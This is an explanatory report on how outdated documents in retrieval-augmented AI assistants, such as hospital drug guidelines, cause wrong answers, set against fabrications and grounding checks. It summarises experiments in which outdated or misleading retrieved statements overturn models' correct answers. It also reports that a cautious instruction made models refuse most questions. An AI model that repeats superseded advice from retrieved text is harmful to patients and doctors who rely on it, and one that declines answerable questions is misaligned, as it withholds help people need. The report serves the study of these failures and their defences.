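In the Spanish guidelines, 77.8% of recommendations were still valid after four years, so *h* = −ln(0.778)/4, or about 0.063 a year.

Now suppose the operator replaces every document with a fully valid version every *T* years, and spreads this work evenly over time. On any given day, the documents' ages are then spread evenly between 0 and *T*. The average share that is stale is

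$$\bar{s}(T) = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^{-ha}\,da = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-hT}}{hT}.$$

When *hT* is small, this is roughly *hT*/2, because the average document is halfway to its next renewal.

In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999) derived the equivalent formula for the share of a copy that is up to date. They worked at Stanford, which kept a local copy of 25 million web pages, and wanted to know how often to re-download each page. To test the assumption that pages change at a constant rate, they downloaded about 720,000 pages every day for four months. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the model's prediction.

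The table applies the formula with *h* = 0.063. Its last column covers answers that depend on three documents, such as one each for a drug's dose, its interactions and the blood tests it requires. If the documents go out of date independently, the chance that at least one is stale is 1 − (1 − *s̄*)³.

| Renewal interval | Average stale share | Answers with at least one stale document out of three |
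|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 9% |
| 3 years | 9% | 24% |
| 5 years | 14% | 37% |

If the operator never renews the corpus, the stale share keeps growing and reaches 22% after four years.

Cho and Garcia-Molina show that if renewals happen at random moments instead of regular intervals, the stale share rises to *hT*/(1 + *hT*). For an average interval of three years, that is 16% instead of 9%. A hospital whose staff replace a guideline when they happen to notice a new one is probably closer to 16%.

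### One thousand answers

Suppose the hospital renews its documents every three years and its assistant answers 1,000 questions, each from one document. About 90 answers come from stale documents. Suppose the model also fabricates something in another 80. Assume that all 170 of these answers are wrong and the other 830 are right. The grounding check removes 90% of the fabricated answers and none of the stale ones.

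| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 928 |
| Fabricated | 80 | 8 |
| Resting on a stale document | 90 | 90 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 17.0% | 10.6% |
| Share of errors that are stale | 53% | 92% |

The check removed 72 wrong answers and no right ones, but nearly all the remaining errors are of a kind it can't detect.

Even a perfect check would leave 90 errors in 920 answers (9.8%). If the hospital kept its imperfect check but renewed its documents every year, about 39 of the 928 delivered answers would be wrong (4.2%). In this example, fresher documents would reduce errors far more than a better check would.

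The assumed fabrication rate is close to the 9.3% that *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) cites for GPT-4 on RAGTruth, a collection of AI responses in which people marked the unsupported passages. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones probably fabricate less. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were fabricated, the check would leave 92 errors, and 98% of them would be stale.

It is generous to assume that a check removes 90% of fabrications with no false alarms. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) ran a detector on 2,700 RAGTruth responses. It caught 740 of the 943 responses that contained unsupported content (78.5%) and wrongly flagged 176 of the other 1,757 (10%).

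At those rates, the hospital's check would remove 63 fabricated answers, 83 correct ones and, by accident, 9 stale ones. Of the 845 answers it let through, 98 (11.6%) would be wrong. The detector was built on Llama 2, another old model, and was the best of five training runs, so these rates are only a rough guide to a current product.

False alarms also become a bigger problem as models improve, because a larger share of alarms are false when fewer answers contain fabrications. Rathmayr and colleagues report that a standard score combining missed errors and false alarms was 0.76 overall but about 0.40 for the two models that fabricated least, which did so in roughly 10% of responses. An operator who wants to replace the assumed 90% therefore needs people to label a sample of the assistant's own answers, including ones that passed.

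### Which stale documents cause wrong answers

The example treats every answer from a stale document as wrong and assumes that users ask about stale and current documents equally often. In *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines* (2002), Wolf, Squillante and colleagues dropped both assumptions for web search. They wanted to minimise "embarrassment", which occurs when a user clicks on a search result and finds that the page no longer fits the query. A stale copy causes no embarrassment if the search engine doesn't return the page, the user doesn't click on it, or the change doesn't matter for that query.

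The same idea works for an assistant. Let *q<sub>i</sub>* be the share of answers that rest on document *i*, *s<sub>i</sub>* the probability that the document is stale, and *d<sub>i</sub>* the probability that its stale version leads to a wrong answer. The share of answers that are wrong because of stale documents is

$$E = \sum_i q_i\, s_i\, d_i.$$

The simple model sets every *d<sub>i</sub>* to 1 and assumes that *q<sub>i</sub>* is unrelated to *s<sub>i</sub>*, which reduces *E* to the average stale share.

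Users may well ask more often about topics that have just changed. A doctor who has heard that the advice on nelaxaban has changed has a good reason to look it up, while few doctors need to check a dose that has been the same for twenty years. If users asked about each stale document twice as often as each current one, 165 of the 1,000 answers would rest on stale documents instead of 90, and 18.6% of the answers delivered after the check would be wrong. If most questions concern routine matters that rarely change, fewer than 90 answers could rest on stale documents. The operator can find out which is the case by counting how often each document appears in the assistant's log and comparing those counts with the publishers' lists of changes.

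Many outdated recommendations differ only slightly from the current ones, which lowers the error rate. *Updated recommendations* gives an example from NICE's fertility guideline. The 2004 version said that the hormones human chorionic gonadotrophin and progesterone each improved pregnancy rates in some women having IVF. The 2013 version recommends only progesterone. A doctor who relied on the old version and chose progesterone would still have given the right treatment.

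Some changes don't affect treatment. Across nine NICE guidelines, the updates replaced 7.1% of the original recommendations, made small amendments to 8.5% and deleted 11.2%. NICE gave a reason for 33 of the replacements, and 11 of those were made for writing style. An operator who counts every change in a publisher's log will therefore overestimate the hazard. The count can also be too low, because NICE did not review the evidence for 70.8% of the recommendations, and some of those may have been out of date.

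If only a third of stale documents led to a wrong answer, the check would leave 38 errors in 928 answers, or 4.1%, and 79% of those errors would still come from stale documents. Models don't always follow an outdated document. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues that included no instruction to trust the document, it overturned 30% of one model's correct answers and 37% of another's. To estimate *d<sub>i</sub>*, the operator could run the assistant on old and new versions of a sample of changed recommendations and ask a clinician whether the differences in its answers would affect treatment.

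### Uneven hazards and late publishers

Using a single rate of change for the whole corpus is convenient but wrong. Suppose half the documents never change and the other half change at twice the average rate, 0.126 a year. With renewal every three years, 17% of the changing half is stale, so 8.4% of the corpus is stale, slightly below the 8.9% from the single-rate formula. Cho and Garcia-Molina prove that, in general, unequal rates with the same average lower the average stale share if the operator renews every document equally often, because further changes to a stale document don't make it any staler.

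That average understates the risk for a doctor in a fast-changing field. In NICE's COVID-19 guidelines, McFarlane and colleagues found that staff updated or withdrew recommendations at a rate of about 0.56 a year, and those on drugs at about 0.71. The overall rate is roughly nine times the Spanish hazard. Even with yearly renewal, about 24% of such recommendations would be stale on average, and the hospital would have to renew them every four months to reduce that to 9%. These figures probably overstate the risk, since about one in six of the updates and withdrawals were minor edits, such as a new link or clearer wording. Still, the Spanish figure isn't safe to use for every topic, so an operator needs a separate hazard for each.

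The constant hazard is also a simplification. In the Spanish data, the hazard was highest in the first year, so a rate fitted to the four-year figure understates how many recommendations go out of date early. Averaging the observed curve directly puts the share of out-of-date recommendations at about 4% for yearly renewal and 11% for renewal every three years.

Changes can also cluster on particular dates. Wolf and colleagues studied the website of the 1998 Nagano Olympics and found that the gaps between updates often didn't fit a constant rate, and that some pages changed at regular times. Changes in law also cluster when they take effect at the start of a year. If every change in a legal corpus came into force on January 1, an operator who renewed the corpus each January 2 would have almost no stale documents all year, while one who renewed it each December 31 would have about 6%, even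 though both renewed it once a year.

The most optimistic assumption is probably that a newly downloaded guideline is fully valid. The Spanish rates are measured from the literature search, not from publication, and the German study found a 25-month gap between the two. Including that gap raises the average stale share from 9% to 20% when guidelines are renewed every three years. With yearly renewal, it is still 15%. The true figures are lower if panels keep up with new trials while they write, and higher if publishers are slow to revise their guidelines. To estimate the effect of this gap, the operator has to record when each publisher last searched the evidence.

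### One error for every user

The 80 fabricated answers and the 90 stale ones also differ in who receives them. A model may invent a dose for one doctor and give the next the right one, but while the 2022 guideline is in the corpus, every doctor who asks about nelaxaban is likely to get the same stale answer of 10 mg, with the same citation.

This makes stale errors harder to catch by asking twice. If fabrications were independent and occurred in 8% of answers, two doctors who asked the same question would both receive a fabrication less than 1% of the time. The true figure is higher because a model tends to repeat some of its mistakes. But two doctors who receive the same outdated dose from a stale source may take their agreement as confirmation.

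The number of errors is also less predictable when many answers depend on the same recommendation. Suppose the 1,000 questions cover 100 recommendations, ten questions each. If each answer had an independent 9% chance of being wrong, the standard deviation around the expected 90 errors would be about 9. If each recommendation has a 9% chance of being stale, and all ten of its answers are wrong when it is, the standard deviation is about 29. The expected number of errors is still 90, but one hospital might have 50 wrong answers and another 130, with ten patients on the same wrong dose.

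Hospitals that buy the same product can share the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of errors in AI forecasting, cites an argument by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that when many institutions use one model, its errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains that they also showed the shared system can look like the best choice to each institution and still make the overall outcome worse. Their argument is about shared algorithms, but it applies equally well to a shared corpus. If one supplier keeps the old nelaxaban guideline, a second opinion from another of its customers adds very little.

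Hospitals have had similar trouble with older software. Many patient record systems contain fixed rules that warn doctors about problems such as dangerous drug combinations. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* reports that defects in these rules are common, often because data codes or terminology change outside the rule. A defect that stops a warning from appearing can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody sees an error message.

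A single repair fixes all the errors that share a stale source. Replacing the nelaxaban guideline corrects the answer for every later user, whereas fabricated doses have to be caught one by one. An operator should therefore count the distinct stale documents behind the wrong answers, as well as the answers themselves, and start by replacing the documents that the most users rely on.

### Test sets that age with the corpus

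Operators often measure accuracy with a test set, a fixed list of questions with reference answers. Suppose the hospital writes 200 questions in January 2026, takes the reference answers from its corpus, and the assistant gets every question right. At the Spanish rate, about 34 of those reference answers will be out of date by January 2029.

If nobody has updated the corpus by then, the assistant will still score 100%, because its answers and the reference answers are out of date in the same way. If the pharmacy has updated the corpus but not the test set, the assistant will give 34 current answers that the test marks as wrong, and its score will drop to 83%. A manager who saw only the scores would conclude that the update had broken the assistant.

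Public test sets already have this problem. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five widely used sets of factual questions, released between 2017 and 2023. They picked out the questions whose answers can change and searched the web for current ones. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to these questions were out of date. One set from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. These percentages are approximate, because the search results were right only about 90% of the time when checked by hand.

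Because the reference answers were outdated, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of the changeable questions, depending on the set. The newer models in the study tended to be marked wrong this way more often because they gave more current answers.

One of the sets supplies a passage with each question, much as a RAG system does. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the outdated reference answers. With the passages, they matched the current facts 12.2 points less often than the reference answers. The old passages shifted the model towards the old answers, which the test marked as correct.

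An operator can avoid some of this by dating every reference answer and checking it against the publisher's current version before each test. The operator can measure the problem more directly by drawing a random sample of the answers users received and comparing each cited passage with the version in force on the day of the answer. If 18 out of 200 rested on a superseded passage, the true share would probably be between 6% and 14%, or a wider range if many of the answers came from the same few documents. This audit measures only the copy delay. To find outdated recommendations that the publisher has not yet revised, someone would have to search the research literature, as the Spanish team did.

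## What models do when given an outdated document

The number of wrong answers a stale corpus causes depends on how often models repeat the outdated advice they retrieve. The hospital example used an assumed rate of 100% at first, and then one third. Several research groups have measured the rate by giving models outdated text. It ranges from under 20% to about 90%, depending on the subject, the instructions and whether the model also has a current document.

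### One outdated sentence

Ahmed and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They used 317 cases in which an accepted answer had been superseded, with 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each case has a question, the current answer and the superseded one. For example, taking vitamin D with calcium was once standard advice for preventing fractures, but official bodies later withdrew or narrowed that advice.

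The researchers asked each model the questions without any document and kept only those it answered correctly. They then added an outdated statement and asked again. If *E* is the set of questions that a model answers correctly alone, its poisoning rate is

$$P = \frac{\text{questions in } E \text{ no longer answered correctly with the outdated document}}{\text{all questions in } E}.$$

This excludes errors the model would have made anyway, which are common when medical advice has changed recently. Without documents, the twelve models in the study got 88% to 100% of questions right when the advice had changed years earlier, but only 61% to 90% when it had changed recently.

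The "documents" were single statements. In the neutral version, the nelaxaban guideline would become "Retrieved documentation from 2022: 10 mg twice a day." Another version replaced the opening with "Most current retrieved documentation", which is misleading for outdated advice. Some prompts also included the instructions "Use the dated documentation above" and "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation".

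The table shows the poisoning rates for two small open models from 2024 on medical questions, 51 for Qwen2.5-7B and 53 for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Label on the outdated statement | Instruction to follow it | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Retrieved documentation" | No | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current retrieved documentation" | No | 61% | 34% |
| "Retrieved documentation" | Yes | 75% | 66% |
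| "Most current retrieved documentation" | Yes | 76% | 66% |

With the neutral label, the instruction made 19 more of each model's answers wrong and corrected none. A milder sentence, "Consider the documentation above when answering", had an intermediate effect. With the "most current" label, the milder sentence gave rates of 68% for Qwen and 45% for Llama.

Operators of RAG systems often give instructions at least as strict as the strongest one tested here. The NICE prototype, for instance, told its models to use only the retrieved passages. Ahmed and colleagues did not test that wording, but the higher rates are therefore probably closer to what a hospital would see.

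Most of the wrong answers repeated the old advice. In one comparison with the follow instruction, 33 of Qwen's 36 failures and 32 of Llama's 35 gave the old advice, and the others were unclear. A grounding check would presumably pass nearly all of the answers that repeated it.

### Larger models and other subjects

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the test in all four subjects with larger versions of the same models. The table shows how many correct answers an outdated statement overturned when the prompt included both the "most current" label and the follow instruction.

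| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39 of 51 (76%) | 34 of 55 (62%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47 of 55 (85%) | 33 of 54 (61%) | 12 of 48 (25%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 of 56 (66%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 11 of 38 (29%) | 20 of 48 (42%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 of 64 (91%) | 26 of 75 (35%) | 7 of 42 (17%) | 21 of 51 (41%) |

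Larger models did not reliably handle outdated documents better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one in medicine and law, but better in software. Outdated documents affected software answers least, perhaps because the models' training data included a lot of newer code that contradicted the old advice, but the experiment can't confirm that.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, was the newest model in the study. Without documents, it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every subject. A single outdated statement then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%). It lost a much smaller share of its correct answers in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though the last two samples are too small to conclude much from.

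The outdated content must have caused the damage, rather than the mere presence of extra text in the prompt. When the researchers gave six open models the current medical statement instead, in the same format and with the same instruction to follow it, no correct answer became wrong. The current statements also corrected 184 of the 186 answers that the models had got wrong on their own (97% to 100% for each model).

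The researchers also looked for where in the model the outdated statement takes effect. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which of two answers it favours at each layer. In the small Qwen model, the outdated statement barely changed this preference in the first half of the layers but moved it strongly towards the old answer in the second half. Llama showed a similar pattern. Stronger instructions more than doubled the number of wrong answers in both models but didn't change the size of this shift much, so the measurement doesn't explain their effect.

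Unlike these statements, real guideline passages include reasons, exceptions and references, which could make old advice more convincing or make its age easier to spot. The automatic judge also made some mistakes, agreeing with human labels on 185 of 200 answers overall but only 42 of 50 in platform policy. These problems make the exact rates less certain, but they can hardly explain a result like 74 out of 83.

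### A whole outdated guideline

Google's researchers tested whole reference articles instead of single sentences. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 630 patient cases on *BMJ Best Practice* topics that had changed, each designed so that the old and new editions would lead to different decisions. The man with mildly raised blood pressure is one of these patients.

Seven Gemini models wrote a management plan for each case, five times in each of four setups. An automatic grader scored the plans on a four-point scale, checking specifically for the updated recommendation. A plan counted as adherent only if it got the top score.

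| What the model received besides the case | Average adherence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.9% |
| Web search results | 75.5% |
| The revised edition | 85.9% |
| The superseded edition | Well below the score with nothing |

The old edition lowered the score of every model, including the newest, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Bergamaschi and colleagues chart the size of each drop but don't give the numbers.

In one respect, this is stronger evidence than the test with single sentences. The prompt called the article "the relevant clinical guideline" but did not tell the models to follow it over what they knew. Much of the old article was presumably still correct, since a revision usually changes only some of the recommendations. A hospital's outdated guideline is also likely to be mostly sound but wrong for certain patients.

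The models also often gave superseded advice when they had no document, which partly explains why they scored only 70.9%. The old edition made this problem worse. Most of their correct plans probably came from up-to-date training, and reading the old edition must have changed some of those plans, because the scores fell.

The researchers chose cases where the editions disagree, so an outdated article would harm answers to a hospital's ordinary questions much less. They also used Gemini models to write the cases and grade the plans, which could favour certain kinds of answer. Doctors' ratings matched the grader's on 178 of 200 plans, but those plans came from a different set of cases.

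A current document doesn't guarantee a correct plan either, and about one plan in seven still fell short with the revised edition. Long articles contain advice for many kinds of patient, and models sometimes apply the wrong part. In the study's main benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.4% with the full article for the condition and 96.2% with only the relevant section.

### Old and new documents together

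If an operator adds a new guideline without deleting the old one, the model may receive both. Ouyang and colleagues built HoH to study this case. They used software to find sentences that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, starting in June 2024. A small language model, trained on 2,000 human-checked examples, separated factual changes from rewording. A larger model then wrote a question for each factual change, along with the current and outdated answers. This produced 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 of them in their tests.

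Without any adjustment for date, the search engine's top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Penalising older documents reduced the outdated share to 50%, but it also reduced the current share to 70%.

The experiment measured the effect on answers by giving models one passage with the current answer and varying the others. The table compares two sets of three passages. In the first set, both of the other passages were irrelevant. In the second, one of them was outdated.

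| Model | Correct answers without → with the outdated passage | Wrong answers without → with the outdated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% → 81% | 4% → 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% → 67% | 5% → 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77% → 54% | 4% → 20% |

In the remaining cases, the models said they didn't know. Ouyang and colleagues report that performance dropped by at least 20%, measured as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. By that measure, the models in the table lost 22, 36 and 39 points. The largest model's share of correct answers fell by only 12 points, but its number of wrong answers more than tripled.

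This happened even though the prompt included today's date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prioritise the most recent information. The order of the passages also affected scores, but in opposite directions for different models. When given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B scored 84 with the newer one first and 61 with the older one first, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 8 with the newer one first and 62 with the older one first. An operator therefore can't solve the problem by using the same order for every model.

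When the search returned only the outdated passage, the models often gave a confident wrong answer. This was worse than when it returned neither the old version nor the current one, because then the models tended to express uncertainty.

All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones handle outdated documents much better. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave recent models the pages needed to answer 144 questions about changing facts, then added outdated pages. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B each lost only about 6 points, from roughly 70% correct to 64%. That is about nine questions, so the estimate is imprecise, but the drop is much smaller than those of the small models in HoH.

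The improvement arises because nearly every misleading document in sets like HoH is older than the correct one, so a model can do well by choosing the newest. Hu and colleagues found that swapping the dates of the correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. They then added pages that were often newer but answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States when the question was about the world. The loss grew to 15 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 8 for Qwen3.8-27B.

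A harder test also included old pages with new publication dates and pages with invented facts. Losses rose to about 27 points for both models. The test doesn't show how much of the loss came from the altered dates alone. Still, old text with a new date is a realistic problem, as NICE's refreshed guidelines show.

These newer results offer little reassurance about the nelaxaban case, where the corpus contains only the 2022 guideline. The models in Hu's test always had the correct page too, so they could compare the two. When GPT-5.5 was given only one outdated statement, it gave up most of its correct medical answers.

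### What happens when a passage loses its date

Old advice may be much more misleading when the passage no longer includes its date. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of statement that lead to the same wrong answer. For example, if a question asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, one statement correctly gives the wage for 2016, while the other claims that the 2016 wage applied in 2015.

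The study's 959 multiple-choice questions also include mismatches of place and identity, so they don't test only outdated information. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered them without extended reasoning. On questions they had answered correctly without any text, the models switched to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases when given a true statement about something else, and in 75.4% when the statement presented the same figure as applying to the question.

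A passage that reads "In 2022, the society recommended 10 mg" is a true statement about another year. If it reads only "The recommended dose is 10 mg", a model asked in September 2026 will probably take it as a claim about today. The undated passage is probably more harmful, and the model may receive it even if the original guideline was clear about its date.

Adding a correct statement almost eliminated the effect of the true but inapplicable ones, and models then chose the wrong answer 0.9% of the time. When the correct statement was paired with a false one, they still chose the wrong answer 21% of the time. That rate was 38% when the false statement came first and 4% when the correct one did. The ranking of two nearly identical dosing passages can be arbitrary, so whether the doctor gets the right dose could depend partly on luck. Larger models that reason before answering may be less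 sensitive to order.

### Failures in deployed tools

These are laboratory results, and failures in products are harder to attribute to an outdated document. The Lexis+ AI answer that relied on the overruled "undue burden" standard is probably the clearest example of such a failure so far.

The later case that the tool cited may well have misled the model. But the overruled decision was one of the most famous in American law, so it would also have come up many times in the model's training data, and the model could have given the same answer without the passage. To find out, someone would need to ask the same model the question with its search switched off. Ahmed and colleagues made this comparison for every question, so they could identify answers that the document made worse.

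### When following documents helps and when it hurts

Trusting documents less can help a model when the document is older than what it learned in training, but it can hurt when the document is newer. For example, a doctor might ask two models about nelaxaban. The first finished training in 2025 and learned a dose of 10 mg, but it receives the 2026 guideline, which recommends 5 mg. The second finished training in June 2026 and learned a dose of 5 mg, but it receives the 2022 guideline, which recommends 10 mg.

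In both cases, the document contradicts what the model learned. If both models always followed the document, the older one would give the right dose and the newer one the wrong dose. Relying on training instead would reverse those results, and would make a model reject new guidelines whenever they differ from the old ones. Hospitals use retrieval largely to deliver new guidelines, so a model that often contradicted its documents would be of little use to them.

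Documents can also supply local rules that a model may not have learned in training. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The US edition recommends a statin for her, while the international edition, following British guidance, does not. Without documents, the Gemini models averaged about 11 points lower on international cases than on US ones. Giving them the right regional edition raised their international score by 18.9 points. The researchers note that scores drop with outdated editions partly because of the same useful ability to follow supplied guidance.

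Whether documents help on balance depends on how many of them are stale. Let *w* be the share of questions that a model gets wrong alone, *c* the share of those errors that a current document corrects, and *f* the share of correct answers that a stale document overturns. If a share *p* of the documents is stale, the benefits and harms are equal when

$$(1-p)\,w\,c = p\,(1-w)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{wc}{wc+(1-w)f}.$$

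On the 87 medical questions from Ahmed and colleagues, the large Llama model got 23 wrong without documents. Current documents corrected all 23 errors, but outdated ones overturned 58 of its 64 correct answers. Supplying documents would therefore lower its accuracy if more than 28% of them were outdated. This break-even point is 41% for the large Qwen model, which made more mistakes without documents. GPT-5.5 got at most 8% wrong without documents, so its break-even point would be no higher than about 9%, even if current documents corrected every error.

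The hospital that renewed its guidelines every three years also had an average stale share of 9%. By this calculation, giving GPT-5.5 those guidelines would do about as much harm as good. That is too pessimistic for most hospitals, because many revisions make little practical difference and no model has learned a hospital's internal procedures. The calculation also assumes that, without the documents, the model is equally accurate on changed and unchanged topics. The exact figure is therefore less reliable than the general pattern, which is that documents can correct fewer errors and spoil more correct answers when the model already knows more.

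Grounding tests don't measure this trade-off, and some, such as FACTS Grounding, penalise corrections from memory. Training a model to do well on such tests might make it more likely to follow old documents, although none of these experiments tested that. A high grounding score is a good sign when an operator's documents are current, but it may mean the model will repeat outdated information when they are old.

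Operators could try softer instructions. In the medical test, removing the instruction to follow the document cut the poisoning rate by about half for both small models. But Ahmed and colleagues tested how well current documents correct errors only when that instruction was in place, so we don't know how much removing it would weaken those corrections. An operator would have to test both effects with old and new versions of the same guidelines.

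Wang and colleagues tried a more cautious instruction, telling models to use only text that applied to the question, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to decline if the applicable text was missing or contradictory. When models received a true statement about the wrong year, place or subject, misled answers fell from 29% to 15%. But correct answers also fell, from 57% to 7%, because the models declined to answer in 78% of cases. Even when they received only the correct statement, their accuracy dropped from 99% to 91%.

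A refusal is much safer than a double dose of a blood thinner, so some hospitals might accept that drawback. However, when a false statement appeared to apply to the question, the instruction reduced misled answers only from 75% to 69%. Those answers effectively followed the instruction, which told models not to correct the text from memory. A nelaxaban passage without a date would look just as applicable, so the doctor would probably still be told 10 mg.

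## Whether a system can notice that a document no longer applies

Nothing in the 2022 nelaxaban guideline shows that a newer one exists. A warning has to come from somewhere else, such as a date, a link to the new version, the model's own memory or the web. Researchers have tried using each of these when a system produces an answer. Some work very well, but usually because someone has already given the system the information the hospital lacks.

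### Dates and end dates

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how old the document is and what date the question concerns. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on the 50 reversals for which they had verified when the old recommendation ended. They showed each model the same old document, question and two answer options twice, changing only the date of the question, from one when the document was still valid to one when it was not. A model that used the dates properly would switch from the old answer to the current one.

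With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. The researchers then added a statement of when the document stopped applying, either as a sentence or in a small table. Qwen switched in all 50 cases with either format, and Llama in 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table. The small versions of both models improved much less, and their share of old answers fell by at most 42 percentage points between the two dates.

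Even a doctor couldn't tell from the two dates alone whether the document still applied, so the poor results with only those dates don't show that the models reason badly about time. The models lacked the end date, and the large ones used it almost perfectly once they had it.

Ahmed and colleagues also examined how the large models use this information, in up to 20 cases per model where the model already favoured the right answer on each date. A model represents each word of a prompt as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. The researchers copied the numbers for the question's date from the prompt where the document was valid into the prompt where it was outdated, without changing the second prompt's wording. The model then favoured the old answer about as strongly as it did when the prompt contained the earlier date. Copying the numbers for the document's own date had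 almost no effect.

Copying the numbers at the first layer is nearly the same as editing the date, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. Some of the components that carried the effect also helped the models compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. The models seem to check validity in the same way they make other comparisons. This would explain why an end date helps so much, since it gives them something to compare with the question's date.

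Smaller models may label a document as outdated and follow it anyway. When asked directly, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical statements "superseded", but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without it. An operator who uses a small model should therefore have ordinary software remove the outdated passage instead of relying on a warning to the model.

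### Why the newest document isn't always right

If the corpus contains both versions, a system can try to rank the current one first. Ahmed and colleagues built an index with one current and two outdated documents for each case, then reordered the best matches for each question by a score. The score was half the document's similarity to the question plus half its recency, with a bonus of 0.1 if the text explicitly mentioned supersession. Recency ran from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest.

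With accurate dates, this lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine, but 53% to 61% of the answers were still wrong. Without dates, the changes ranged from a 4-point drop to a 1-point rise, and none was statistically significant. With incorrect dates, the method never chose the current document in any subject, which was worse than ignoring dates.

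Even when dates are accurate, the newest document can be wrong. Suppose the hospital adds the 2026 nelaxaban guideline to its corpus in March, and in August its newsletter reprints an old article with the 10 mg dose. The newsletter is now the newest document about the dose, but the dose it gives is wrong. If the society had instead gone back to 10 mg in August because of a larger study, the newest document would be right.

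| | The newsletter reprints old advice | The society reverses its decision |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 10 mg | 10 mg |
| March 2026 | 5 mg | 5 mg |
| August 2026 | 10 mg | 10 mg |
| Correct dose in September 2026 | 5 mg | 10 mg |

Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, uses this kind of example to prove that no fixed rule can always give the right answer from the values and their order alone. The rule receives the same sequence (10, 5, 10) in both cases, so it must return the same dose, which will be wrong in one of them. A better model can't solve this because the input doesn't distinguish the two cases.

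Yadav tested how adding old statements to a store again, as if someone had reopened an old file, affects answers about 130 values that had changed in software projects. The accuracy of a search that sorted its results by recency fell from 51% to 7%. Yadav's own system, which replaces a stored value when a new one arrives, fell from 98.5% to 10.8%. A rule against reinstating any value the system had already retired brought its accuracy back to 97.7%.

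That rule would fail if the society did return to 10 mg, because the assistant would keep recommending 5 mg. Yadav acknowledges this. To handle both changed and repeated recommendations, the corpus has to record which kind each document contains. Yadav also tested the rule only on the cases that had exposed the problem. The company behind the research sells such a system, and the tests used small models, so the percentages deserve some caution, though the proof doesn't depend on them.

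### Links between versions

A system can avoid guessing from dates if it stores which document replaced which. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a system that does this with a graph, a network of linked entries. Each document's entry links to its versions in order, and each version links to its passages. Other entries describe what changed from one version to the next. The system takes these changes from published change lists where they exist. Otherwise, it compares the two texts and has a language model describe the differences.

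A language model first classifies each question as being about the content of a particular version, the list of versions, or a change between versions. For a question about content, the system then searches only the passages labeled with the right version, so the retriever doesn't have to choose between two nearly identical passages.

Huwiler and colleagues evaluated their method on their own test of 100 questions about 34 technical documents. With DeepSeek-R1 70B, they reported 90% accuracy, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. On questions that named a version, the scores were 100% and 55%. The advantage was much smaller with Llama 3 8B, at 55% against 47%.

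A later revision of the paper includes a larger test with newer models. With GPT-5.4-mini, VersionRAG answered 94.4% of 869 software questions correctly, and ordinary retrieval answered 40.5%. On UK legislation, with the same model, VersionRAG scored 74.8% and ordinary retrieval 24.5%. The authors wrote both the system and the tests, which suit its strengths, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

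An operator may not need the graph. Huwiler and colleagues also tried a plain filter that identified the right document and version, then searched only the matching passages. It scored 85.5%, against 86.1% for the graph without its record of changes. The full system's advantage came mostly from questions such as "In which version did this function disappear?", whose answer may not appear in any single document. A doctor who wants today's dose rarely asks such questions, so accurate version labels would give the hospital most of the benefit.

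The doctor also doesn't name a version, so the hospital needs a rule for which one applies by default. "The latest" isn't always safe because, as Huwiler and colleagues write, "version order is not time order". Software projects often maintain several versions in parallel, as Python's developers do, and may issue a security fix for an old version after a newer one has come out. VersionRAG also can't yet match a calendar date to a version, so the lawyer couldn't use it to find out which dose was the accepted standard in January.

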